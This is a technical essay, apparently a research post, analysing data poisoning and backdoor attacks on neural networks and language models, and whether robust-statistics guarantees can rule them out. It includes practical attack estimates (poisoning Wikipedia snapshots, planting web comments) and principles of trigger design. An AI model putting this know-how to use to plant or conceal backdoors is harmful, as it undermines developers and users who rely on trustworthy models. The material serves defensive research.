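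Six datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes after their maintainers were warned about the attack. These hashes are fingerprints that reveal whether an image has changed. Checking them stops this attack but also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched the original files.

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a periodic snapshot. An attacker who can predict when an article will be copied can edit it just beforehand, so that the snapshot keeps the change even if an editor soon reverses it. The researchers estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way, ignoring limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts. The resulting ε depends on the corpus. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT,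 a language model from 2018, so ε could have approached 5%. In Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents, so ε would be about 0.004%.

An attacker can reach more pages through public comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training corpora, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They simulated an attack by replacing existing comments with poisoned ones. About 72% of the poisoned comments survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of crawled pages. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page.

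The 0.13% is a share of the pages crawled, but ε is a share of the pages a model trains on, and the filters discard most honest pages too. If honest pages survived extraction and filtering at the same rate as poisoned ones, the attacker could poison up to 3.4% of the final documents. The limit on the contamination term would then be about 1.8, which is vacuous. The share of words is much smaller because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. If every page had 750 words, the comments would make up about 0.17% of the training text.

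These figures are for an attacker who comments on every page that has a comment section, which is 34 million pages in a crawl of a billion. They may be too high, since Graf and colleagues could not see defences against automated posting that run on a site's own servers. But an attacker who wanted only 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

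The amount of deliberate poison found in practice is much smaller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI use to feed misleading or worthless text to web crawlers. They found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a published training corpus. These counts are minimums, because the researchers searched only for output from addresses disclosed on Reddit. Filters do not necessarily keep such material out. Of the code samples from one poisoning service, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. A standard filter for training code passed 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code.

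### The cost of not knowing ε

A developer can measure how much of the training set an attacker could reach, but not how much an attacker has changed. Robust estimation is still possible, because the formulas for the median and the ρ̃-posterior do not contain the contaminated fraction ε. But it is hard to say how far off the estimate could be without knowing ε.

*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) derives how much longer a confidence interval for the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 must be when the contamination fraction ε is unknown. If the analyst knows ε, the shortest reliable interval has length of order 1/√n + ε. If the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%, the length is of order 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)). Even with clean data, this length shrinks only like 1/√(log n), because the interval must also be reliable if the data are contaminated.

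For example, suppose a million observations look exactly like a clean sample from N(0.01, 1). The usual 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.008 to 0.012. But the true distribution could also be N(0, 1), with 5% contamination making up the difference. Contamination can't do this for values below about −5.1, but most samples of a million contain no values that low. A reliable interval must therefore include both 0 and 0.01.

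More data shortens the confidence interval very slowly. Luo and Gao also give a formula for its length that accounts for the analyst's upper limit on ε. For clean data and a limit of 5%, the length is about 0.019 with a million observations and 0.011 with a trillion, ignoring constants. An analyst who knew the data were clean would get 0.001 and 0.000001. For some distributions with heavier tails, such as Student's t, more data does not shorten the interval at all.

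The penalty disappears if the analyst can establish that ε is at most about 1/√n. This limit is 0.1% for a million observations but 0.001% for ten billion documents, well below what the comment attack could reach. To benefit fully from a larger corpus, a developer would need stronger evidence that it is clean.

In many dimensions, there is also a computational difficulty. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, show that efficient algorithms can estimate the mean at the best possible rate without knowing ε, but that confidence sets are harder. For statistical query algorithms, halving the width of the set raises the required resources to roughly the fourth power, so a task that took a million observations could take 10²⁴.

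The penalty for not knowing ε depends on what the attacker can corrupt. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) shows that adapting to an unknown ε is possible in linear regression when only the noise is contaminated. This result is of little help against an attacker who writes whole training examples, including the inputs.

### Cases at the edge of the model

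Huber's model allows duplicated poison, because if Q gives all its probability to one document, independent draws from Q are identical copies. An attacker who plants exactly ten copies of each of 25 documents departs slightly from independent sampling. Blanc and Valiant show that an adversary who fixes an arbitrary list of points without seeing the sample is equivalent to Huber's, given the larger sample their result requires.

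Honest mistakes can count as contamination too. Suppose annotators mislabel 3% of a set of images and an attacker poisons another 0.01%. If P is the distribution of correctly labelled images, ε is 3.01%, and the limit on the contamination term is about 1.6, which is vacuous. If P includes the annotators' mistakes, ε is only 0.01% and the limit is about 0.005, but the guarantee then applies to closeness to a distribution with 3% wrong labels. Any errors included in ε count equally, whether careless or planted, although their effects on a network differ greatly. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random label noise, while a tiny amount of adversarial noise can produce targeted mistakes.

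The contamination model does not cover tampering with a checkpoint, the file that stores a network's saved parameters. Someone with access to this file can insert a backdoor after training has finished. Even if the training set is clean (ε = 0) and every theorem about the estimator holds, the file no longer contains the parameters the estimator produced. A more robust estimator would not help, but a cryptographic hash recorded at the end of training would reveal the change.

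## The size of the bounds for a neural network

For the attack on the 13-billion-parameter language model, the ρ̃-posterior's error bound is above 30, even on a generous count of the data, and any bound above 1 is vacuous. The contamination term is below 0.0001, but the complexity term alone is above 30. This bound therefore does not support premise 2, which says that the error bound is small even for a model as large as a network.

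### How much contamination the bound can absorb

The limit of about 52ε on the contamination term applies to the distance from the contaminated distribution P*, and it passes 1 near ε = 1.9% even with unlimited data. For the distance from the clean distribution P, the triangle inequality gives about 63ε, which passes 1 near ε = 1.6%. The simpler form of the inequality, which doubles the bound and adds ε, gives about 105ε and passes 1 just below ε = 1%.

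These limits are a poor guide to how the method performs in practice. The ρ̃-posterior did well in the one-parameter experiments of Khribch and Alquier, which used 200 observations, even though the bound is vacuous at that sample size. With δ = 0.05, the confidence term alone stays above 1 until there are about 575 observations. A vacuous bound is not evidence that a method is fragile or that it is safe.

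### Observations per parameter

The complexity term grows with the Catoni dimension d. A model has dimension d if the parameters whose H² is within r of the best have a prior probability of at least (r/c)^d. In a regular model, where each of the p parameters has a separate effect on the distribution, d is p/2.

With d = p/2 and c = 1, the complexity term depends only on the number of independent observations per parameter.

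| Observations per parameter | Complexity term |
|---|---|
| 20 | 32 |
| 1,500 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 |
| 250,000 | 0.01 |

Setting c = 1 is optimistic for large models. For a normal mean with a million coordinates, a standard normal prior and a true mean at the centre of that prior, c is about 46,000. The complexity term then falls below 1 only at about 3,700 observations per parameter.

The 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiments trained on about 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, the usual ratio for getting the best language model out of a fixed computing budget. This ratio gives a complexity term of 32 if every token counts as an independent observation, but that assumption is far too favourable. If each document counts as one observation and the average document has 1,000 tokens, there are only 0.02 observations per parameter. The theorem then does not apply, because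 with c = 1 it requires at least 1.85.

Developers train some smaller models for much longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 per parameter. The complexity term would be about 0.8 if tokens were independent. If each 1,000-token document counts as one observation, the model has about two observations per parameter, and the bound is vacuous again.

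### Smaller constants

Part of the problem is the choice of λ, the parameter that sets how much weight the posterior gives to the data. Khribch and Alquier use λ = n/8, but their proof also works for smaller values. The table repeats their calculation for two smaller values, again for a regular model with c = 1.

| λ | Contamination term | ε at which it reaches 1 | Observations per parameter for a complexity term of 1 |
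|---|---|---|---|
| n/8 | 52ε | 1.9% | 1,500 |
| n/16 | 17ε | 5.6% | 870 |
| n/100 | 11ε | 8.6% | 3,300 |

Halving λ to n/16 improves every part of the bound. The constants 104, 384 and 192 in the main bound fall to about 35, 270 and 135. For an attacker who comments on every page with a comment section and so poisons 3.4% of the documents, the contamination term falls from 1.8 to 0.6. As λ/n approaches 0, the contamination term approaches 10.7ε, which reaches 1 near ε = 9.2%. But the complexity term then grows in proportion to n/λ, so a very small λ helps only when data are almost unlimited. No choice of λ brings the required sample size close to 20 observations per parameter.

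### A robust estimator for ReLU networks

Chen's regression estimator, which models only the distribution of the label given the input, has a theorem specifically for ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the model, the label is normally distributed around the network's prediction, with a known standard deviation σ.

Like the ρ-posterior, the estimator compares candidates in pairs, but with a different test. To test a network f against another network g on one example, it assigns 1 if the label is more probable under g than under f and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the probability of getting a 1 if f were right. When f and g have equal standard deviations, the label is more probable under the network whose prediction is closer to it.

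Suppose σ = 1, f predicts 0 and g predicts 2. A label is closer to 2 when it exceeds 1, which happens 15.9% of the time if f is right. Labels above 1 therefore score 0.841, and all others score −0.159. The average score is 0 if f is right. If g is right, it is 0.683, which is the total variation distance between the two predicted distributions. A label of 8,000 scores 0.841, the same as a label of 1.1.

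The estimator adds up the scores over the sample, finds the strongest rival of each f, and chooses the f whose strongest rival does least well. Chen measures the error by ℓ, the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of the label, averaged over inputs. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

ℓ(Q*, Q_f̂) ≤ 3ℓ(Q*, 𝒬) + 291.2√(V/n) + 14573.4V/n + √(8(ξ + log 2)/n),

plus a negligible term if the search for f̂ is slightly inexact. Here Q* is the true distribution of labels given inputs, Q_f̂ is the estimated one, and ℓ(Q*, 𝒬) is the distance from Q* to the best network in the class. V is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of points, each with its own threshold, for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of values above and below the thresholds.

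The contamination term in this bound has a small constant. If a fraction ε of the data is arbitrary and the rest follows a network in the class, ℓ(Q*, 𝒬) is at most ε, so the first term is at most 3ε. Chen also bounds the distance to the clean network directly, with a factor of 2 instead of 3. The probability of contamination may differ between observations, so the theorem also covers a fixed set of planted outliers. Chen notes that performance hardly declines as long as ε is small compared with √(V/n).

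The complexity terms are far worse, and together they fall below 1 only when n is at least 112,000 times V. A network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel in a small image of a handwritten digit, and two hidden layers of 100 units each has 88,701 parameters. Chen's formula bounds its VC dimension by 5.95 million, so the theorem requires about 670 billion observations. MNIST, the standard set of such images, has 60,000 for training. The formula may overstate the VC dimension, which Chen says typically matches the number of parameters, but even if V were only 88,701, the theorem would require about 10 billion observations.

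A smaller network has a lower V but may fit the data worse, and any misfit adds to the first term. How small the network can be depends on the function it has to learn. If we know only that a function of k inputs is smooth to order α, the best achievable squared error shrinks like n^(−2α/(2α+k)). With α = 1 and 784 inputs, halving the squared error takes 2³⁹³ times as much data. Chen avoids this slow rate by assuming that the function is a composition of simpler functions, which networks can approximate efficiently. Under that assumption, the estimator achieves the best possible rate of convergence, although the large constants remain.

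### Why the error is of order ε instead of √ε

Contaminating a fraction ε of a distribution moves it by at most ε in total variation, but by up to about √(ε/2) in Hellinger distance. Chen's theorem therefore limits the network's prediction error to order ε, while the theorem for the ρ-estimator, the non-Bayesian counterpart of the ρ-posterior, limits it only to order √ε. With a million observations, and ignoring constants, Chen's guarantee starts to weaken at a contamination fraction of about 0.1%, and the ρ-estimator's at about 0.0014%.

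Chen compares two upper bounds, which need not reflect how the estimators behave, but here the difference also appears in the comparisons between candidates. Suppose the clean data come from N(0,1), and compare the true mean, 0, with a small rival mean s. With Baraud and Birgé's contrast ψ, a clean observation counts against the rival by s²/8 on average, while an outlier far enough out on the rival's side counts in its favour by almost 1. A fraction ε of such outliers therefore makes the comparison favour the rival whenever s is below about √(8ε), which is 0.028 for ε = 0.01%.

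In Chen's test, the clean evidence against a wrong mean is about 0.4s, so it shrinks in proportion to s instead of s². An outlier still counts for at most 1, so a fraction ε of outliers can hide only an error of order ε. Once the complexity terms are negligible, Chen's bound limits this error to about 5ε, or 0.0005 for ε = 0.01%. The better contamination term does not come with a slower rate, because both complexity terms are of order √(V/n) when measured in the same distance, apart from a logarithmic factor in the ρ-estimator's.

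### Results for heavy-tailed noise

Other theorems about robust training of networks cover a milder problem. *Robust Nonparametric Regression with Deep Neural Networks* (Shen, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the noise in the labels is independent of the inputs but may have heavy tails. In one illustration, where 20% of the noise had a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1, least squares broke down but Huber regression gave a reasonable fit. An attacker can violate the independence assumption by mislabeling only one kind of input.

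The complexity terms in this literature are no more favourable. In *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), the bound for a network of depth D and width W depends on an effective sample size of n/((DW)² log(DW)). For depth 2 and width 100, the 60,000 digit images give an effective sample size of about 0.3. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off for smoother networks, where a larger architecture approximates the target better but reduces the effective sample size.

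### Effective dimension

Networks often predict well with far more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters must be a poor measure of their complexity. The Catoni dimension can reflect this, because it depends on the prior probability of good parameters rather than on the number of parameters.

The model y = abx + noise is a very small network with two weights, a and b. Only their product affects the output. The pairs with the best product lie along a curve, and the near-best pairs form a strip around it with a width proportional to √r. When the best product is not zero, the prior probability of the strip is also proportional to √r, so d = 1/2. A regular model with two parameters would have d = 1. Large networks contain many such redundancies, and some remove far more than half of the dimension.

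The corresponding exponent in singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this kind, is the learning coefficient. Its definition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of H², but the two exponents agree when the density ratios are bounded. The learning coefficient is at most p/2 if the prior gives positive weight to the region around the best parameters, and it can be much smaller.

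With c = 1, the complexity term falls below 1 at about 2,950 observations per unit of d. If tokens were independent, the model trained on 260 billion tokens would need a d below 88 million, or 1.4% of the value for a regular model. If the independent units were documents of 1,000 tokens, it would need a d below 88,000, or 0.0014%. Values that low are conceivable, but mathematicians know the learning coefficient exactly only for some simple architectures, such as networks without nonlinear units. The exponent also describes very small r, whereas the bound depends on the prior probability at a particular r, and a large c can cancel part of the gain from a small d.

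### Bounds from compression

PAC-Bayes bounds can exploit redundancy more practically. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the failure of the classical bounds for language models largely to the models' immense number of parameters. The remedy is a prior that gives higher probability to models with short descriptions. If a model fits the training data and a short file can describe it, the complexity term is small, however many parameters the model has. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) points out that tight bounds need priors with enough weight on predictors that perform well, which is much the same condition as a small Catoni dimension.

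Lotfi and colleagues used compression to compute non-vacuous bounds for language-model pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the approach to fine-tuning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class satisfies

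true average reward ≥ training reward − (1 + 1/√k) × √((C log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ))/(2m)),

where m is the number of training prompts, k is the number of answers the model generates to each prompt, and C is the size in bits of the compressed change to the model. With 10,000 prompts, many answers per prompt, δ = 0.05 and C = 100, the penalty is about 0.064. Storing a billion parameters at 16 bits each would instead make C equal to 16 billion, and the penalty would stay above 1 until there were about 5.5 billion prompts.

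To make C small, Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher model without any restriction on its size. They then train a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, sometimes only one, and round those numbers. The students kept 84–97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning, and their changes were on average about 15,000 times more compressible than the teachers'. In mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the students' actual accuracy and exceeded the base model's accuracy by 9–51%.

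The theorem holds for any training procedure because the bound depends only on the final model and its training reward, so it does not need premise 4, which requires the network to be the estimator in a robust-statistics theorem. It still assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one clean distribution. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) makes the same assumption and applies a similar method to language models that grade other models' answers.

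### Bounds that allow for poisoning

No published PAC-Bayes bound appears to both allow for contamination and be non-vacuous for a large network. The bound of Khribch and Alquier allows for contamination but is vacuous at that size, and the compression bounds have no contamination term. Several results outside the PAC-Bayes literature cover poisoned networks.

*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) proves a bound that does not depend on the number of parameters. The training objective is the worst average loss over all distributions within a certain range of the training data. The range allows for replacing a fraction α of the examples, for small changes to every input, and for sampling error up to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of r. If the attacker has poisoned less than α of the data, the objective is at least as large as the true test loss with probability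 1 − e^(−rn + O(1)), where n is the number of training examples. When the loss is the error rate, allowing for poisoning adds at most α to the error on the training set.

The guarantee's weakness is the O(1) term, which does not grow with n but depends on the size of the data space. The guarantee covers every parameter value, and a large network can fit each training image and its immediate surroundings while misclassifying everything else. Such a network has a training error of 0 and a test error close to 1, unless most new images are very close to training images. The guarantee therefore can't be informative until the training set is dense enough to cover most of the images that might occur. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the objective did exceed the test loss whenever α was about equal to the corrupted share or larger. But those experiments flipped labels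 at random, which is much weaker than a deliberate attack.

In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who adds a trigger to a share α of the training images in one class and leaves their labels unchanged. They bound the error on clean images by (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) times the error on the poisoned training set, plus a complexity term of order √(mW²D²/N)/(1 − α), where m is the number of classes, W the network's width, D its depth and N the number of training images. The proof applies a classical bound to a part of the training set that is still an independent clean sample. For ten classes, width 100 and depth 2, the complexity term is about 2.6 with 60,000 images and 0.1 with 40 million, ignoring constants and assuming α is small.

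*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) obtains non-vacuous bounds for small networks by calculating how far an attacker could have moved the parameters at each step of a particular training run. For a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, trained to predict household electricity use, the bounds on its error remained non-vacuous even when the attacker could alter every example by a limited amount. Adding layers or units weakened the bounds.

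A contamination term is easy to add to the compression bounds. If an attacker reads a clean set of prompts and replaces a fraction ε of them, the theorem of Zhu and colleagues still holds for all models at once on the clean set, including whichever model the poisoned training produces. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the replacement changes the average training reward by at most ε, so subtracting ε from the guaranteed reward restores the guarantee. If the attacker replaces 1% of the prompts, the guaranteed reward falls by one percentage point, compared with a loss of 0.52 on the H² scale for the ρ̃-posterior. The developer needs an upper limit on ε to know how much to subtract.

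Premise 2 can thus hold for a fine-tuned model with a very short description, although it fails for the ρ̃-posterior of a large network. The guarantee is for the average reward on clean prompts, which a developer with trusted test data can measure more directly. If the developer tests the model on 10,000 clean prompts not used in training, there is at most a 5% chance that the measured average exceeds the true one by more than 1.2 percentage points. This holds for any model size and any amount of poison in the training set.

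## Average error and behaviour on rare inputs

Premise 3 is that a small value of a bounded distance rules out the harm the attacker wants. This holds when the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy, but not when the attacker plants a backdoor. The distances in these theorems are averages over the clean distribution, like a score on clean test data, so the model's behaviour on a trigger that almost never appears in clean text barely affects them.

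### What a small distance allows

Suppose two models that predict a label from an input make identical predictions outside a set of inputs T, such as all texts that contain a certain phrase, but disagree completely inside it, so that any label with positive probability under one model has probability zero under the other. The total variation distance between the models is the average, over clean inputs, of the total variation distance between their predictions, and the same holds for the squared Hellinger distance, H². Both distances between predictions are 0 outside T and 1 inside it, so both averages equal P(T), the probability that a clean input is in T.

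A guarantee that H² is at most B therefore allows total failure on any set of inputs whose probability under the clean distribution is at most B. In the attack on the 13-billion-parameter model, ε was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the simpler limit on the contamination term for the distance from the clean distribution, 105ε, is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Even with unlimited data, the ρ̃-posterior of Khribch and Alquier could satisfy this guarantee and still fail on one clean input in 6,000. A trigger phrase can be far rarer. If one clean document in a billion contains it, total failure on those documents accounts for only 1/170,000 of the distance that the guarantee allows.

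Better constants do not solve the problem, because even the contamination term for Chen's estimator, at most 2ε or 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, is 3,200 times the probability of the phrase. No estimator can guarantee a total variation distance much below ε under Huber's model, so a guarantee below 10⁻⁹ would need an ε of about 10⁻⁹, less than one poisoned document in a corpus of this size. If honest text never contains the trigger, even a distance of zero is not enough, because zero in the distance Chen uses means only that two predictions agree with probability 1 over the input distribution. They can still differ in any way on inputs that never occur.

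A small average H² guarantees high overall accuracy if every input has one correct label and the classifier chooses the label it considers most probable. When the classifier is wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the H² between its prediction and the correct answer is at least 1 − √(1/2), or about 0.29. The error rate is therefore at most 3.4 times the average H². If the average H² is at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, the classifier errs on at most 0.06% of clean inputs.

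### The local contamination rate

The contamination fraction ε describes the training set as a whole. What matters for a trigger is the local contamination rate, the share of poisoned examples among the training examples in T:

r = εQ(T) / ((1−ε)P(T) + εQ(T)).

If the attacker puts the trigger in every poisoned example, Q(T) is 1. The table gives r for this attack, and for the same amount of poison in a corpus with 100 times as much clean data.

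| Clean probability of T | r at ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | r with 100 times as much clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.016 | 0.00016 |
| 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Within T, the labels follow Huber's model with r in place of ε. An attacker can therefore make two clean predictions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most r/(1−r). For r = 0.016, this limit is about 0.016, and a robust estimator can recover the clean behaviour almost exactly. Once r reaches 1/2, the limit is 1, so the attacker can make any two predictions indistinguishable.

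For example, suppose that all honest documents continue the phrase the same way, either with A or with B. If r is at least 1/2, the attacker can make half of all documents with the phrase continue with A and half with B, whichever continuation is honest. The training examples in T then look the same in both cases, so no estimator can recover the honest continuation from them alone. An estimator would also need examples from outside T and an assumption that connects them to T.

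Adding clean data barely helps, because few of the new documents contain the trigger. At this ε, a training set with 250 poisoned documents contains about 156 million documents of the same length. A one-in-a-billion phrase would appear in an average of only 0.16 honest documents in that set. With 100 times as much clean data, it would appear in about 16, still far fewer than the 250 poisoned documents. Bringing r down to 1/2 would take 250 billion honest documents. This fits what Souly and colleagues found, that larger training sets did not require more poisoned documents.

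### Excess capacity

A high local contamination rate harms a model only if the model can behave differently on T than elsewhere. Even a linear classifier can do this if the clean data leave part of the input unused.

Suppose the corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean image. A linear classifier gives each image a score, which is a weighted sum of its pixels, and predicts class 1 if the score is at least 0. Training minimises half the sum of the squared weights plus the hinge loss, which for an example with label y (1 or −1) is max(0, 1 − y × score). The attacker adds one image that is black except for a corner value of 2, and labels it 1. No other image affects the corner weight w, so w minimises w²/2 + max(0, 1 − 2w), which gives w = 0.5. The added image doesn't change the other weights or any prediction on a clean image. But anyone who sets the corner of a clean image to 6 adds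 3 to its score, which puts every image that scored −3 or more in class 1.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear classification and regression, the poisoned and clean models are equivalent in this way on clean data whenever those data have an unused direction. The distance between the two models on clean data is then exactly zero, yet the backdoor works on every image. The training objective is convex, so a better optimiser would not remove the backdoor.

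If the clean data use every direction, the attacker can choose a direction at random and make the poisoned example very large. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels, the theorem needs an example whose vector norm is roughly 10,000 times that of the largest clean image, which a simple range check would reject. Peinemann and colleagues report that much smaller examples achieved 100% success on real data sets, but they did not study whether filters would catch them. They also extend the theorem to sufficiently wide ReLU networks, provided training moves the weights only a limited distance from their random starting values.

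*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines a general measure of this spare flexibility, called memorization capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that a class of models can label arbitrarily while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1. For example, if 100 of the 784 pixels are black in every clean image, linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least 100.

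Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if the capacity for the sets that a trigger can produce is at least 1, and that no attack can meet their definition of success if this capacity is 0. Their attack needs on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/a poisoned examples, where V is the VC dimension, a is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. This number does not depend on the number of clean examples, so the attack works at an arbitrarily small ε if there are enough clean examples. The number is sufficient, but far fewer poisoned examples can be enough, as the one-example attack on linear models shows. If the capacity is k, an attacker can plant k different triggers at once.

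A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has no spare capacity if the clean data fill a convex region without gaps, because any shift of the boundary changes the labels of some clean inputs. A more flexible class of models can have spare capacity even if the data cover the whole input space. Manoj and Blum give the example of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that may switch between two labels up to a fixed number of times. Two spare switches are enough to relabel a single point, which has probability zero. A large network is closer to this case, since it can memorise isolated examples with little effect on its other predictions.

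A class can also easily have zero capacity without being safe. For example, a class has a capacity of 0 if it can relabel a set of probability 10⁻⁹ under the clean distribution, but no set of probability zero. Relabelling that first set would still be enough for an attacker.

### How success depends on the trigger

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analyse a backdoor that is an exact case of Huber contamination. The contaminating distribution Q consists of clean inputs shifted by a fixed trigger vector and given the attacker's label. They find that the best trigger direction is the one in which the clean density falls fastest, which for normally distributed data is the direction with the smallest variance.

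The local contamination rate explains why. A normal variable lies more than six standard deviations above its mean about once in a billion draws. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a trigger must have length 6 to reach such rare inputs in the first direction but only 0.6 in the second. Wang and colleagues prove that for normal data the trigger's length must grow like √(log n) for the attack to succeed, where n is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the trigger therefore needs to be only about 22% longer than with a million. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works, which may explain why invisible changes to images can work as triggers.

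These results hold for a fixed ε. The model's error on triggered inputs is bounded by roughly its average error on the poisoned distribution divided by ε, plus a term for the overlap between clean and triggered inputs. With ε = 20% and an average error of 1%, the first term is 5%, so the backdoor works reliably. With ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, the average error would have to be below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the bound to fall below 100%. Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack succeeds as ε approaches zero.

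They use the same trigger in training and afterwards, and in that setting a larger trigger helps the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the trigger used after training, because a sticker on a road sign is limited in size, and varies the trigger's strength in the training data. The attack is then most successful when the training trigger has intermediate strength.

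If the corner pixel of the poisoned image has value r, training sets that pixel's weight to r when r is below 1 and to 1/r when r is above 1. The weight is 0.5 for r = 0.5, 1 for r = 1 and 0.1 for r = 10. A small weight is enough to fit a very strong trigger, so a trigger of ordinary size then has little effect.

For squared loss and data with many dimensions, Flynn and colleagues prove that the trigger's effect on the model is proportional to α/(b + cα²), where α is the trigger's strength in training and b and c depend on the data and the share of poison, ε. When ε is small, the best α for the attacker is proportional to 1/√ε, so with a hundredth of the poison, the best training trigger is ten times as strong. Accuracy on clean data also rises with α, so a developer who monitors only that accuracy would see it improve even while the attack is becoming more effective. They saw the same patterns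 in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, which they trained to separate two classes of photographs with 5% of the training examples poisoned.

### When the attacker knows the target

A targeted attack needs no trigger, since the attacker can design the poison for the chosen input. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees the clean training set and a target drawn at random from the clean distribution, then replaces a fraction ε of the training examples. The learner's error is the probability that the attacker can cause a mistake on the target.

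If some classifier in the class is always right on clean data, the best achievable error is of order εV, because the attacker can use the whole poisoning budget on whichever target comes up. Suppose there are V rare inputs, each with clean probability 2ε, and the label of one reveals nothing about the labels of the others. The attacker can flip the labels on half of the target's copies, which uses a fraction ε of the training set and leaves the learner to guess. The rare inputs have total probability 2εV, and the guess is wrong half the time, so the error is about εV. An attacker who had to poison the data before learning the target could do this to only one of the rare inputs, for an average error of about ε.

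Hanneke and colleagues reach the optimal rate by dividing n training examples into about 7εn blocks, training a classifier on each block and taking a majority vote. With a million examples and ε = 0.01%, there are 700 blocks of about 1,430 examples. The attacker can replace 100 examples and so corrupt at most 100 classifiers. To win the vote, the attacker needs at least 250 of the 700 classifiers to be wrong about the target input before the attack. If the average classifier errs on 1% of inputs, at most 2.8% of inputs can have that many classifiers wrong. The margin of the vote also provides a certificate for each prediction.

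The rate gives no useful bound for a large network. If V is about 13 billion, the number of parameters in the poisoned language model, then εV is about 21,000 at ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, far above 1. The guarantee also covers only targets drawn from the clean distribution. With an error of 0.1%, the attacker can still succeed on one clean input in a thousand, and these could include every input that contains a one-in-a-billion trigger.

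Noise in the labels makes the problem harder. Suppose a learner must predict the next toss of a fair coin after seeing a million tosses, and an attacker knows the next toss and can change 0.1% of the data. Without an attack, every method is wrong half the time. Under attack, a learner that predicts the majority outcome is wrong about 98% of the time. This is because the number of heads is within 1,000 of half a million in 95% of samples, and in those samples the attacker can reverse the majority by changing at most about 1,000 tosses. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least about twice as many errors as the best classifier in the class.

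Randomisation removes most of this weakness. If the learner picks 1,000 tosses at random and predicts their majority, the sample contains only one poisoned toss on average. One toss changes the majority about 2.5% of the time, so the error is about 52.5%.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to general classes of classifiers. For a finite class of m classifiers, the method draws one from a Gibbs posterior with a uniform prior, so each classifier's probability is proportional to exp(−λ × training error), with λ = √((log m)/ε). For a thousand classifiers and ε = 0.01%, λ is about 263, and the attacker can change each classifier's weight by at most 2.7% before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. With a million examples and λ = n/8, the value Khribch and Alquier use for their bound, the same attacker could change a weight by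 a factor of 270,000. A λ chosen for a bound on average error can therefore leave individual predictions vulnerable to poisoning.

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the smallest excess error a learner can guarantee, relative to the best classifier, is of order √(εV), up to logarithmic factors. With V = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.01, a hundred times the rate without label noise. More data does not remove the excess, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which it stays at this level for infinitely many sample sizes. The upper bound, including constants, is 36√(εV) × log(e/(εV)), which is below 1 only if εV is less than about four in a million.

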